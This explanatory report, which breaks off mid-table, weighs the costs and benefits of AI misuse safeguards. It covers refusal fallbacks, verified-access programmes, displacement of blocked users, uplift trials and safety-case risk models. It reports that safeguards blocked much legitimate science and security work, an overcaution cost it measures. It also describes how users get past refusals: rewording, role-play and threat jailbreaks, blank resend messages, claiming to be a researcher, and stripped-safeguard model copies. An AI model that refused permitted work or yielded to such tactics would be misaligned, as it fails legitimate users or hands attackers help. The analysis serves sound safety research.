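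In August, Anthropic used the 85% figure for all biology-related fallbacks in its tests, but in September it applied the figure only to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) then reported 85% fewer interventions for "medical or biology questions", without mentioning that professional research remained blocked.

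### What the safeguards did to test scores

Benchmark results give a rough idea of how much the blocks hinder users. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable refused. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead, the score fell to 55.56% and Fable dropped from second place to 94th.

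Only questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly can explain the drop of 37.6 percentage points. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions on what is essentially a science exam. Both scores describe what a customer might experience, but neither measures Fable's own knowledge of science. A user with the fallback on would hardly notice a difference in accuracy, while a company that hadn't enabled it would get no answer to more than a third of the questions.

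Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A few subjects had large losses, which neither this average nor the 5% figure shows.

The fallback matters more on difficult tasks, where Opus 4.8 is a poorer substitute. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long and complicated jobs. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8. Those tasks may have been harder to begin with, so the 5-point gap isn't a reliable measure of what users lost.

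Another safeguard made independent testing harder. For Fable 5, Anthropic kept all prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false alarms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

### Verified access and its costs

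Anthropic and OpenAI both treat verified access as the main remedy for professionals whose work the safeguards block. Each company checks a professional's identity and then relaxes the safeguards for them. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities.

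OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, had grown to three levels by May. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) compares how each level handles a request for code that demonstrates a published flaw, which a security team might use to check a repair. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and may offer safer help, such as a tool that looks for affected software. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the code but won't test it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to a small number of specialists under stricter checks, writes the code and tests it on a live system. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable.

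Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved defenders looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models, and in September the company said access to Mythos models would follow soon. A similar programme lets approved scientists use Mythos 5.1 for biology. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how business customers without direct access to Mythos 5 can have it scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model to write an attack. This seems safer than open access and less frustrating than a block, although it only helps with tasks already built into the product.

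Verification excludes many people with good reasons to use the models. Moussouris expects most organisations never to qualify for Mythos, including those that most need help. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, so a hospital in another country couldn't get it, however strong its case. Organisations that qualify still have to apply and wait for approval.

Criminals also have a reason to steal verified accounts, since taking over a defender's account gives them the defender's looser safeguards. This is presumably why OpenAI requires these users to have logins that resist phishing. An identity check can't prevent an approved employee from misusing the model, so OpenAI still blocks some activities, such as stealing passwords, even for users with trusted access.

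Access levels can also make published results harder to interpret. According to R&D World, OpenAI obtained some of Astra's cybersecurity results with an access level called Daybreak Blue rather than the default settings. A customer with an ordinary account might see quite different behaviour.

### Attacks prevented and flaws left unfixed

During these changes, Anthropic published fallback rates, block rates and the results of simulated attacks, but no estimate of how many real attacks the safeguards prevented or how many software flaws went unfixed because a defender got a weaker answer or none. Its critics haven't published such estimates either. Moussouris argues that the blocks leave organisations more exposed, but she doesn't name one that suffered a breach as a result.

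Anthropic could answer part of the question from the traffic it kept. Reviewers could use a random sample of fallbacks to estimate how many came from people attempting serious misuse, and check how often Opus 4.8 finished the blocked task. But this wouldn't show whether a fallback prevented harm, because an attacker who gave up might have failed even with Fable's help, and one who switched to another company's model might have succeeded. Unfixed flaws are even harder to count, because they are in other companies' software and may go unnoticed until an attacker finds them.

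## Where do blocked users go?

A block prevents harm only if the person can't get the same result some other way. When a safeguard stops someone, they have roughly four options, and the effect of each depends on what they wanted.

| What the user does | If the user meant harm | If the request was legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | The harm doesn't happen | The user loses the whole benefit |
| Rewords the request | If it works, the block prevented nothing, though the company may have a record of the attempts | The user loses a little time |
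| Changes model | Harm falls only as far as the other model is less useful | The user loses time and perhaps quality |
| Changes method, for example to a search engine or a human helper | Harm falls by whatever the AI would have added | The user does the task more slowly |

A substitute that works well for a blocked hospital often works well for a criminal too, so blocking may not produce the ideal outcome, in which attackers give up and everyone else finds an alternative.

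### A simple model of displacement

Suppose a safeguard blocks *B* harmful attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. A share *d* of them move elsewhere and succeed there at a relative rate *r*, where 1 means that they do as well as they would have done with the original model. The number of harmful successes avoided is

*B*(1 − *dr*).

Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 harmful attempts (*B* = 100), 60% of them move elsewhere (*d* = 0.6), and half of those succeed (*r* = 0.5). Then 60 attempts move and 30 succeed, so the safeguard has prevented 70 harmful successes, although the company logged 100 correct blocks.

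The safeguard's net benefit is the damage it prevents minus the loss to legitimate users. Suppose each harmful success would do $1,000 of damage, and the safeguard also blocks 10,000 legitimate requests at an average cost of $5. It then prevents $70,000 of damage and costs legitimate users $50,000, for a net gain of $20,000. If better substitutes appear, so that *d* rises to 0.9 and *r* to 0.8, the safeguard prevents only 28 harmful successes, or $28,000 of damage. Legitimate users still lose $50,000, for a net loss of $22,000.

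A block can also increase harm directly if *dr* is greater than 1, which could happen if attackers move somewhere that nobody monitors and do more damage there. If *d* is 0.6, *r* would have to exceed about 1.67.

Nobody seems to have measured *d* or *r* for people who misuse AI, partly because a company can't see what its users do after they leave. The available evidence comes from ordinary chatbot users, a national ban, and older research on crime and social media.

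### What people do after a refusal

Chat logs show part of what users do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed two collections of real conversations with 15 models, the newest from 2025. People who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies, so simply comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer would be misleading. But models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another, and such conversations can be matched. In one matched pair that opened with the same request for a violent gangster's speech, the user who got a refusal left and the user who got an answer carried on.

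Kireyev could precisely measure the effect of a refusal for 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven, a refusal made people 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. In the other six, there was no clear effect. Adjusting for what people had asked made a large difference. For the model Koala-13B, it reduced the gap from 21 percentage points to 3.

Most users who stayed after a refusal didn't accept it. Of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal, 58% repeated or reworded the request and 20% tried jailbreak tactics such as role-play or threats. After an ordinary answer, 6.5% of follow-ups used such tactics. With one GPT-3.5 model, 41% of the follow-ups to a refusal were blank messages, which make the model try again. In a spot check, the model often then produced what it had just refused.

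These figures don't give a value for *d*, because people who abandoned the idea, opened a new chat or went to a rival company all look the same in the log. Kireyev also included any request that an automated filter scored as even slightly risky, so many of these people were probably harmless.

Some people keep using a chatbot but stop giving it the tasks it fails at. In the pilot for *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system for collecting users' own accounts of their chatbot conversations, one participant got frustrated and "just resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well". That participant was frustrated by poor answers rather than refusals, but a security analyst who is repeatedly blocked might do the same. The company's log would then show a regular customer and a falling refusal rate.

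The wording of a refusal may also affect what people do next. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people rate 3,840 exchanges with chatbots while imagining a harmless or malicious motive. Participants liked full answers best, whichever motive they imagined, and disliked flat refusals most. "Partial compliance", which gives general information but no usable detail, provoked less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal.

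A company might conclude that it should give vague answers to stop people from switching, and this could work on an attacker who doesn't notice that anything is missing. But Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative and contains no explicit refusal, so an honest analyst who gets one may not realise that it's time to try another tool. Fable 5's hidden safeguard had the same problem. The study also measured opinions rather than behaviour, and survey participants pretending to be malicious may be a poor guide to real criminals.

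### Changing to another model

Two studies use votes from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to their prompt and vote on which is better. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 of these comparisons. According to Kireyev's summary, refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated how these preferences affect market shares. They used a discrete-choice model, which assumes that people pick the option they value most. The model uses many such choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feature, such as the quality of an answer or the chance of a refusal. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more, which let weaker open-source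 models compete for risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that if every model had to follow the same refusal rules, the market could become more concentrated in favor of the proprietary ones.

Refusals give people a reason to move, while the lower quality of the open models keeps *r* below 1. Choosing the other model takes one click on LMArena, which shows both answers on one screen, but elsewhere a user may need a new account or a powerful computer. Uniform rules would reduce *d* by leaving fewer places to go, but they would also somewhat reduce competition and be hard to enforce on copies that people have already downloaded.

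Some security workers have switched models, as Hugging Face did when it moved to GLM-5.2. techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes a smaller case from November. A senior engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product. It found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer didn't want to wait several days and hand over an identity document for verified access, and instead used open-weight models, including GLM 5.3, which confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

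In both cases the substitute worked, so the block wasted time and lost goodwill but left no known flaw unfixed. People who never found a substitute have less to report, so such accounts probably understate the loss. The accounts also show that an attacker faces few obstacles, since a criminal could use GLM 5.3 on the same terms.

People planning violence also seem to have many other models to turn to. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, reports in CTC Sentinel (2026) on the pilot of the organisation's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. His team sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The models fully refused 57% of the time. About a third of the responses gave more help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack than an ordinary web search would. Two of the models, whose safety training had been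 removed by outsiders, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

An attacker may not need to switch models. In a pilot, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher instead of stating a harmful purpose, although the technical content of the request was the same. The pilot used no jailbreaks or follow-up questions, so a persistent attacker would probably succeed more often.

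The benchmark is stronger evidence that some models comply than that their answers are good enough to be useful. Some models that complied may have given bad advice, and CTC Sentinel notes that removing a model's refusals can make it less capable. However, 9 of the 27 models produced at least one technically accurate, usable answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Hadley's organisation built the benchmark and he argues for more testing of this kind, so he has some interest in alarming results.

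Hadley also cites a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights became public in July. On average, the model reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American systems. The ratio of these numbers, about 0.6, would be a poor estimate of *r* because *r* depends on what an attacker gains from an incomplete attack. It could be close to zero if the attacker gains nothing until the final step, or much higher if the early steps already expose customers' data. As open-weight models improve, *r* will rise, so a block that works today may prevent much less harm in a year.

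### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A national ban shows what happens when many people lose access to a model at once. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used the activity of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare those in Italy with those in Austria and France. They report that output in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the country banned ChatGPT, then recovered. They think the programmers probably lost the time looking for ways around the ban.

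The 50% figure covers only "releases", finished versions of software that programmers publish for others to use, by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. About 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a given day, and the ban reduced this by about 1.2 percentage points. Three other measures of their activity showed no clear change, and none of the four measures changed clearly among programmers without a listed organisation. With eight comparisons, a single result like this could be due to chance.

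Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and adds Spain to the comparison. It found no significant overall change in how much code the Italians produced, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with faulty code or distracting them.

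A third analysis, in *Beyond Code* (2025), found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. The three studies used different samples and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. But together they give little support to the claim that losing ChatGPT halved programmers' output, and they leave it unclear whether the short-term effect was a loss at all.

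The evidence that people looked for workarounds is more consistent. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches in Italy about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by about 52 points on a 100-point scale, then faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to an anonymity network that are hard to block, was about 9% higher over the week. These figures cover all internet users in Italy, and a search for a VPN doesn't prove that anyone used one to reach ChatGPT.

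People responded to the ban within days, so a measurement from a block's first two days may be a poor guide to its lasting effect. The ban is much weaker evidence about refusals, because it took away every use of ChatGPT, while a refusal stops one request and leaves the rest of the product available. An Italian who got round the ban with a VPN reached the same model with the same refusals, so this was closer to rewording a request than to finding a more permissive model. People could also use Claude, Google's Bard and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot throughout the ban. GitHub records ordinary programming, so these studies can help estimate only the loss to legitimate users, not *d* or *r* for criminals.

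### Crime prevention and banned communities

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, and their findings are more encouraging than the chatbot evidence. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier, for example with better locks or lighting. Displacement appeared in 26% of the evaluations' 574 checks for side effects. The opposite happened in 27%, where crime fell in places or categories that the measure hadn't targeted, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

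The 26% is a share of checks, not of crimes, so it isn't an estimate of *d*. *Appendix A*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guidance for police, explains that reviewers counted any result "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and recommends using the figures only as a general guide. But the Center adds that where displacement does occur, it tends to be smaller than the original gain. A national evaluation of New Deal for Communities, a programme for deprived English neighbourhoods, had more positive findings. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions* reports virtually no displacement and fairly widespread benefits in neighbouring areas.

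Clarke and Weisburd suggest in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* that benefits may spread because offenders don't know how far the added risk extends. A burglar who hears about new cameras on one street may avoid the next street too. Similarly, a fraudster who loses an account with one AI company might assume that the others are watching. If so, *B*(1 − *dr*) would understate the benefit, because it counts only the attempts that the safeguard blocked.

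The criminologists' results may not carry over to AI, though. A burglar who has to find another street faces travel, unfamiliar houses and perhaps new neighbours who notice strangers, whereas a blocked user can open another chatbot in a new browser tab. Displaced burglaries also tend to appear in local police records, while a person who moves to a downloaded model can no longer be observed.

Bans of online communities are a closer comparison, because moving to another website is also easy. In 2015 the discussion site Reddit banned two communities, one devoted to mocking fat people and the other to racism. According to *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), a review of the research, many members left Reddit and those who stayed used far less hate speech. The bans worked on Reddit itself, but this doesn't show what the members who left did elsewhere, just as a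 drop in attacks on one company's model doesn't show whether the attackers moved to another.

Studies that followed users to their new sites had mixed results. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) tracked two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved from Reddit to their own websites. Activity fell in both, but r/The_Donald's users showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation than before, so fewer people may have been doing more harm each. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) cites a study of followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory on Voat, a site with looser rules than Reddit's. When Voat shut down, roughly half of them moved to another site called Poal. With *d* at 0.5, each person who moved would have to do twice as much harm as before to cancel the benefit.

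Displacement also varies with who the users are. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) found that a conspiracy community survived the move from Reddit to Voat better than a community that mocked fat people. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) found that bans reduced the total online attention influencers received, even though they could move elsewhere. It also cites research in which users of the social network Parler consumed as much fringe material after Amazon stopped hosting the site as they had before.

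Influencers need an audience, and an extremist forum needs members, so a ban hurts them even if they find a new site. A scammer who wants a chatbot to write fraudulent emails doesn't need other users to move too. Evidence from bans on influencers and forums may therefore understate how much AI misuse would move elsewhere after being blocked.

Reddit has also used a milder measure called quarantine, which restricts a community without removing it. Quarantine greatly reduced the number of people who joined but hardly changed how existing members behaved. An AI safeguard might similarly discourage people with a passing interest in doing harm while barely slowing those committed to it.

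### When removable safeguards are worth having

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) builds this difference into a mathematical model of how a developer should release a dangerous AI model. The mathematical model includes three groups: sophisticated attackers, who can get a comparable AI model elsewhere or remove safeguards; opportunists, who misuse what is easy to get; and defenders, who use the AI model to protect others.

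Restricting access delays each group until it finds an adequate substitute, so its effect depends largely on which group finds one sooner. In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43, so restriction gives the attackers an advantage. If attackers instead took five years and defenders eight months, releasing an equally useful model to both groups would, after one year, have added about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders', because most defenders would have found a substitute by then anyway.

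Commey also asks whether a developer that publishes a model's weights should bother with safeguards that experts can remove. Sophisticated attackers end up with the same abilities either way, so they drop out of the comparison. Leaving aside one-off losses, the safeguards are worth including if

*δm* > *fP* + *b*.

Here *m* is the yearly harm that opportunists would do without safeguards, and *δ* is the share of it that safeguards deter. *P* is the harm that defenders could prevent each year with an unrestricted model, *f* is the share of that protection lost to friction, and *b* is the value of any other benefits lost.

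In Commey's illustrative figures, *m* and *δ* are both 0.62, *f* is 0.13 and *b* is 0.06, in arbitrary units. *P* is 1.5 if each unit of defenders' capability prevents one unit of harm. The safeguards then prevent about 0.38 units of harm a year and their drawbacks amount to about 0.26, so they are worth having even though every expert can remove them. If they deterred less than about 41% of opportunistic misuse, they would do more harm than good.

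The conclusion depends heavily on how much of the harm comes from opportunists. Suppose a safeguard blocks 100 attempts, 20 by experts who all get round it and 80 by opportunists. Half of the opportunists move elsewhere, and a quarter of those succeed. Thirty attempts still succeed, so the safeguard prevents 70, the same as in the first example. But if each expert's attack does 50 times as much damage as an opportunist's, the safeguard prevents only about 6% of the harm.

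Commey varied 13 of the model's inputs across 2,048 combinations and compared four policies. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6% of the combinations, giving defenders early access before a public release in 31.3%, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18.3%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in only 6.8%. These percentages depend on the input ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities. With wider ranges, keeping the model under the developer's control was best almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

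The main set of combinations also assumed that safeguards deter at least 30% of opportunistic misuse, which may be too optimistic. According to CTC Sentinel, versions of open-weight models with their safeguards removed are available on the same public sites as the originals and are just as easy to download. An opportunist who knows this can avoid the safeguards without any technical skill by downloading one of those versions instead.

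## Can controlled trials test safeguards before harm occurs?

Commey's model depends on how much misuse a safeguard deters, and a developer can't wait for attacks to happen before estimating that. A controlled trial can measure something close to it in advance. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without an AI system and compare the results. Uplift is how much better people perform with the system than with the resources they would otherwise use. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated than people who don't.

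Organisations use the word "uplift" differently, which causes some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, use it for any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has used it for help that bad actors might get in causing real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model, with no people involved.

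### Why two groups aren't enough

Most uplift trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, which shows whether a model helps. To find out whether a safeguard works, researchers need three groups, or "arms": people without AI, people with the AI system and its safeguards, and people with the same system without safeguards. If *N*, *S* and *U* are the shares of people who succeed in these three arms, then

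- *U* − *N* is what the unprotected system adds,
- *S* − *N* is what the system still adds with its safeguards on, and
- *U* − *S* is what the safeguards prevent.

Suppose 5% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with a protected system. The system clearly still helps, but the safeguards could be useless or very good:

| No AI (*N*) | AI with safeguards (*S*) | AI without safeguards (*U*) | Share of the uplift that safeguards remove |
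|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 5% | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The trial also needs a group without AI. If 20% of people succeed using AI with safeguards and 25% succeed using AI without them, the safeguards prevented some successes, but the trial can't show whether AI helped any of the 20%.

The extra arm can require many more participants. A trial needs about 50 people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25% at the usual significance level. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 25% to 20%, it needs about 1,100 per arm.

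The same design could measure how much safeguards hinder legitimate work. If the task were to investigate a simulated break-in, for example, *U* − *S* would be the share of defenders who failed because of the safeguards. That would be a much closer measure of missed threats than the number of refusals in a student competition.

### Novices at a computer

Two trials from February 2026 tested whether AI helps novices with biology that has dangerous uses. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people eight sets of difficult questions and computer-based tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants worked either with access to several leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with only the internet.

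Accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure, that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each condition. AI helped on seven of the eight sets. On the other, the researchers had given everybody the key scientific paper, which may have removed much of AI's advantage.

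The evidence is more limited than the total of 57 participants suggests. Only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets, and they alternated between AI and no AI from one task to the next instead of being assigned at random. The other 47 worked on the two sets of coding tasks, usually one task each. Novices with AI scored higher than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices could take 90 minutes or more.

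Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. But assisted novices did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model alone. In a trial by Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford, models alone also did far better than members of the public who used them for medical advice.

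A model's own score is therefore a poor guide to what a person will achieve with it. Novices may not know what to ask, or may not recognise the right answer when several models disagree. This also affects how to judge safeguards, because a classifier that blocks half of a model's correct answers could make a large difference to an attacker who relies on every answer, but none to one who would have failed to use them correctly anyway.

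### Did the safeguards make any difference?

The models in this trial kept at least some of their safeguards. When the researchers tested models alone on one set of tasks, two models refused most or all of the requests. But Zhang and colleagues don't list which filters were running, and they had no group using the same models without safeguards. Such a group's accuracy might have been 18%, which would mean the safeguards did almost nothing, or 40%, which would mean they prevented most of the uplift.

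They nevertheless conclude that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. Their main evidence is that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. That description is misleading because participants weren't asked specifically about safeguards. They wrote notes after each task, with prompts about where they had got stuck or frustrated, and a language model searched the notes for complaints about safety filters. The 89.6% is the share whose notes had no such complaint. Someone who got a refusal and then asked another model might not have mentioned it.

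The labels also seem unreliable. The language model applied the label "LLM refusal" to 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those without it, who had no model to refuse them. The published percentages for the AI condition all fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of people in the trial, so each "participant" may be one person's notes on one set of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers would deter misuse better than refusals, because people who are refused know to look elsewhere. They didn't assign anyone to receive misleading answers, so this remains a hypothesis. A trial could test it but would need to include honest users, who might act on the same wrong answers.

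### Novices in a laboratory

Knowing the right answer may not be enough to carry out laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, using materials chosen to be safe. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

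The main outcome was completing the three core tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% |

People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

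Other results suggest a modest benefit. More people reached the intermediate step with AI than without it for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and those with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome would have been if more people had completed the tasks.

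The two trials' results are compatible. AI could help people answer questions without helping them much with hands-on laboratory work, and participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written, computer-based and laboratory studies, and recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user. An organised group might turn information into results better than a lone novice, while an insider with approved access might not face the safeguards at all.

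The laboratory trial ran the models without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues don't mention removing the models' trained refusals, so some protection may have remained, but the AI arm is still closer to *U* than to *S*. No arm used the models with classifiers, so the trial tests the effect of access to AI rather than the effect of safeguards.

The trial does put an upper limit on what classifiers could have prevented. Even a perfect safeguard could only have brought people back to the success rate without AI, so the most it could have prevented is *U* − *N*. The estimate of this difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. In this setting, perfect classifiers would probably have prevented no more than about 7 completions per 100 people. More capable models could raise that limit, and the ones tested are more than a year old.

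The two studies can't be combined into a three-arm trial by taking *S* from the computer trial and *U* from the laboratory study. Their tasks were so different that subtracting one value from the other would be meaningless.

### Trials that come closer

A table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a three-arm trial that Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts and two versions of Claude 3, one with safety training and one trained only to be helpful. This design seems right for isolating the effect of safety training, though it would not test classifiers or account bans. The trial found no significant uplift, but with about ten people per arm, it could have detected only a very large difference.

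*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with participants. One experiment used a version with its guardrails removed, and another, with 814 people, used the standard version. The guardrails didn't seem to reduce the model's ability to promote conspiracy beliefs.

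The researchers tested the models with and without guardrails in separate experiments and didn't randomly assign people between them, so differences between the two sets of participants could hide a small effect. But a simple explanation for the result is that the standard model's safeguards almost never intervened. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, it tried to do so 97% of the time. The researchers then tried another safeguard, telling the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This made its claims noticeably more accurate, particularly when arguing for a conspiracy.

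### What can go wrong in a trial

Keeping a control group from using AI is increasingly hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now include AI-written answers and that participants can use a chatbot after hours. If people in the no-AI group use AI, their results improve and the measured uplift shrinks. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on participants' devices and network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

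A control group without AI may also be the wrong comparison, because users blocked by a safeguard can often switch to another model. To estimate how much a new safeguard will achieve, a developer needs a comparison group that uses the best model already available to everyone.

Products also change during a trial. Participants in the laboratory trial gained access to GPT-5 in the fifth or sixth week of the study. In a trial of safeguards, the filters can change as well as the model. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards so often in the summer of 2026 that the results of an eight-week trial might have described a product that was no longer on sale.

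Researchers also can't ethically ask hundreds of novices to make a real weapon, so they use harmless stand-ins. But a classifier designed to react to dangerous subjects may ignore a harmless one, in which case *S* would equal *U* however good the classifier was. One solution is to train a copy of the safeguard to treat the stand-in subject as forbidden. The trial would then test that copy, and the developer would have to show that the real safeguard works equally well on the real subject.

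Researchers also disagree about what a trial should produce. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a small pilot study, argues that formal significance tests don't make sense for uplift and that researchers should describe how AI changes the way people work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead tightens the significance threshold for new causal claims from the usual 0.05 to 0.005, which would require larger trials.

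Descriptions can help explain a result, such as why novices with the best models still turned to YouTube. But a developer deciding whether it can relax a classifier needs an estimate of how many more people would succeed. A small trial can contribute to that estimate if the researchers report the interval and don't treat "not significant" as "no effect".

### From test results to a risk estimate

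Even a perfect trial would show only how often people succeed. To estimate the harm, a developer also has to know how many people will try and how long they will keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could combine all three in a safety case, the structured argument that safety engineers use.

The attacker in their example is a novice working alone, with less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. They assume that safeguards cost this person time and that some attackers will run out of patience. The method has four steps:

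1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what the attacker would need.
2. A red team tries to get answers to them from the protected system, and the developer records how long this takes.
3. Experts estimate how the chance of success grows with time spent, both without AI and with an unprotected model. They also estimate how many people will try each year and how long they will persist.
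4. The developer adds the delay from step 2 to the times for the unprotected model and calculates the expected harm.

The developer doesn't ban red team members' accounts during the main test, because bans would interrupt it. A separate test measures how long a ban would delay an attacker, and the developer adds that time to the results.

The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

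where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from each success, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long attackers persist. The integral is simply the average chance of success across all attackers. The three situations have different success curves, which can be labelled *p*<sub>N</sub>, *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>U</sub> to match the three arms of a trial. (The paper's formula for the risk without AI contains the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

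Safeguards enter through the delay. If work that takes time *t* with the unprotected model takes an extra time *e* with safeguards, then

*p*<sub>S</sub>(*t* + *e*) = *p*<sub>U</sub>(*t*).

For example, if an attacker has a 6% chance of success after two months of work with the unprotected model, and the safeguards add two months, the attacker needs four months to reach 6%. The protected system's added risk is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without AI.

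### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some kind of attack, and safeguards double the time that any amount of progress takes. Suppose also that someone who works with the unprotected model for only two weeks has no chance of success.

| Attackers give up after | Attempts per year | Chance of success without AI | With unprotected AI | With protected AI |
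|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 months | 20 | 1% | 6% | 2% |
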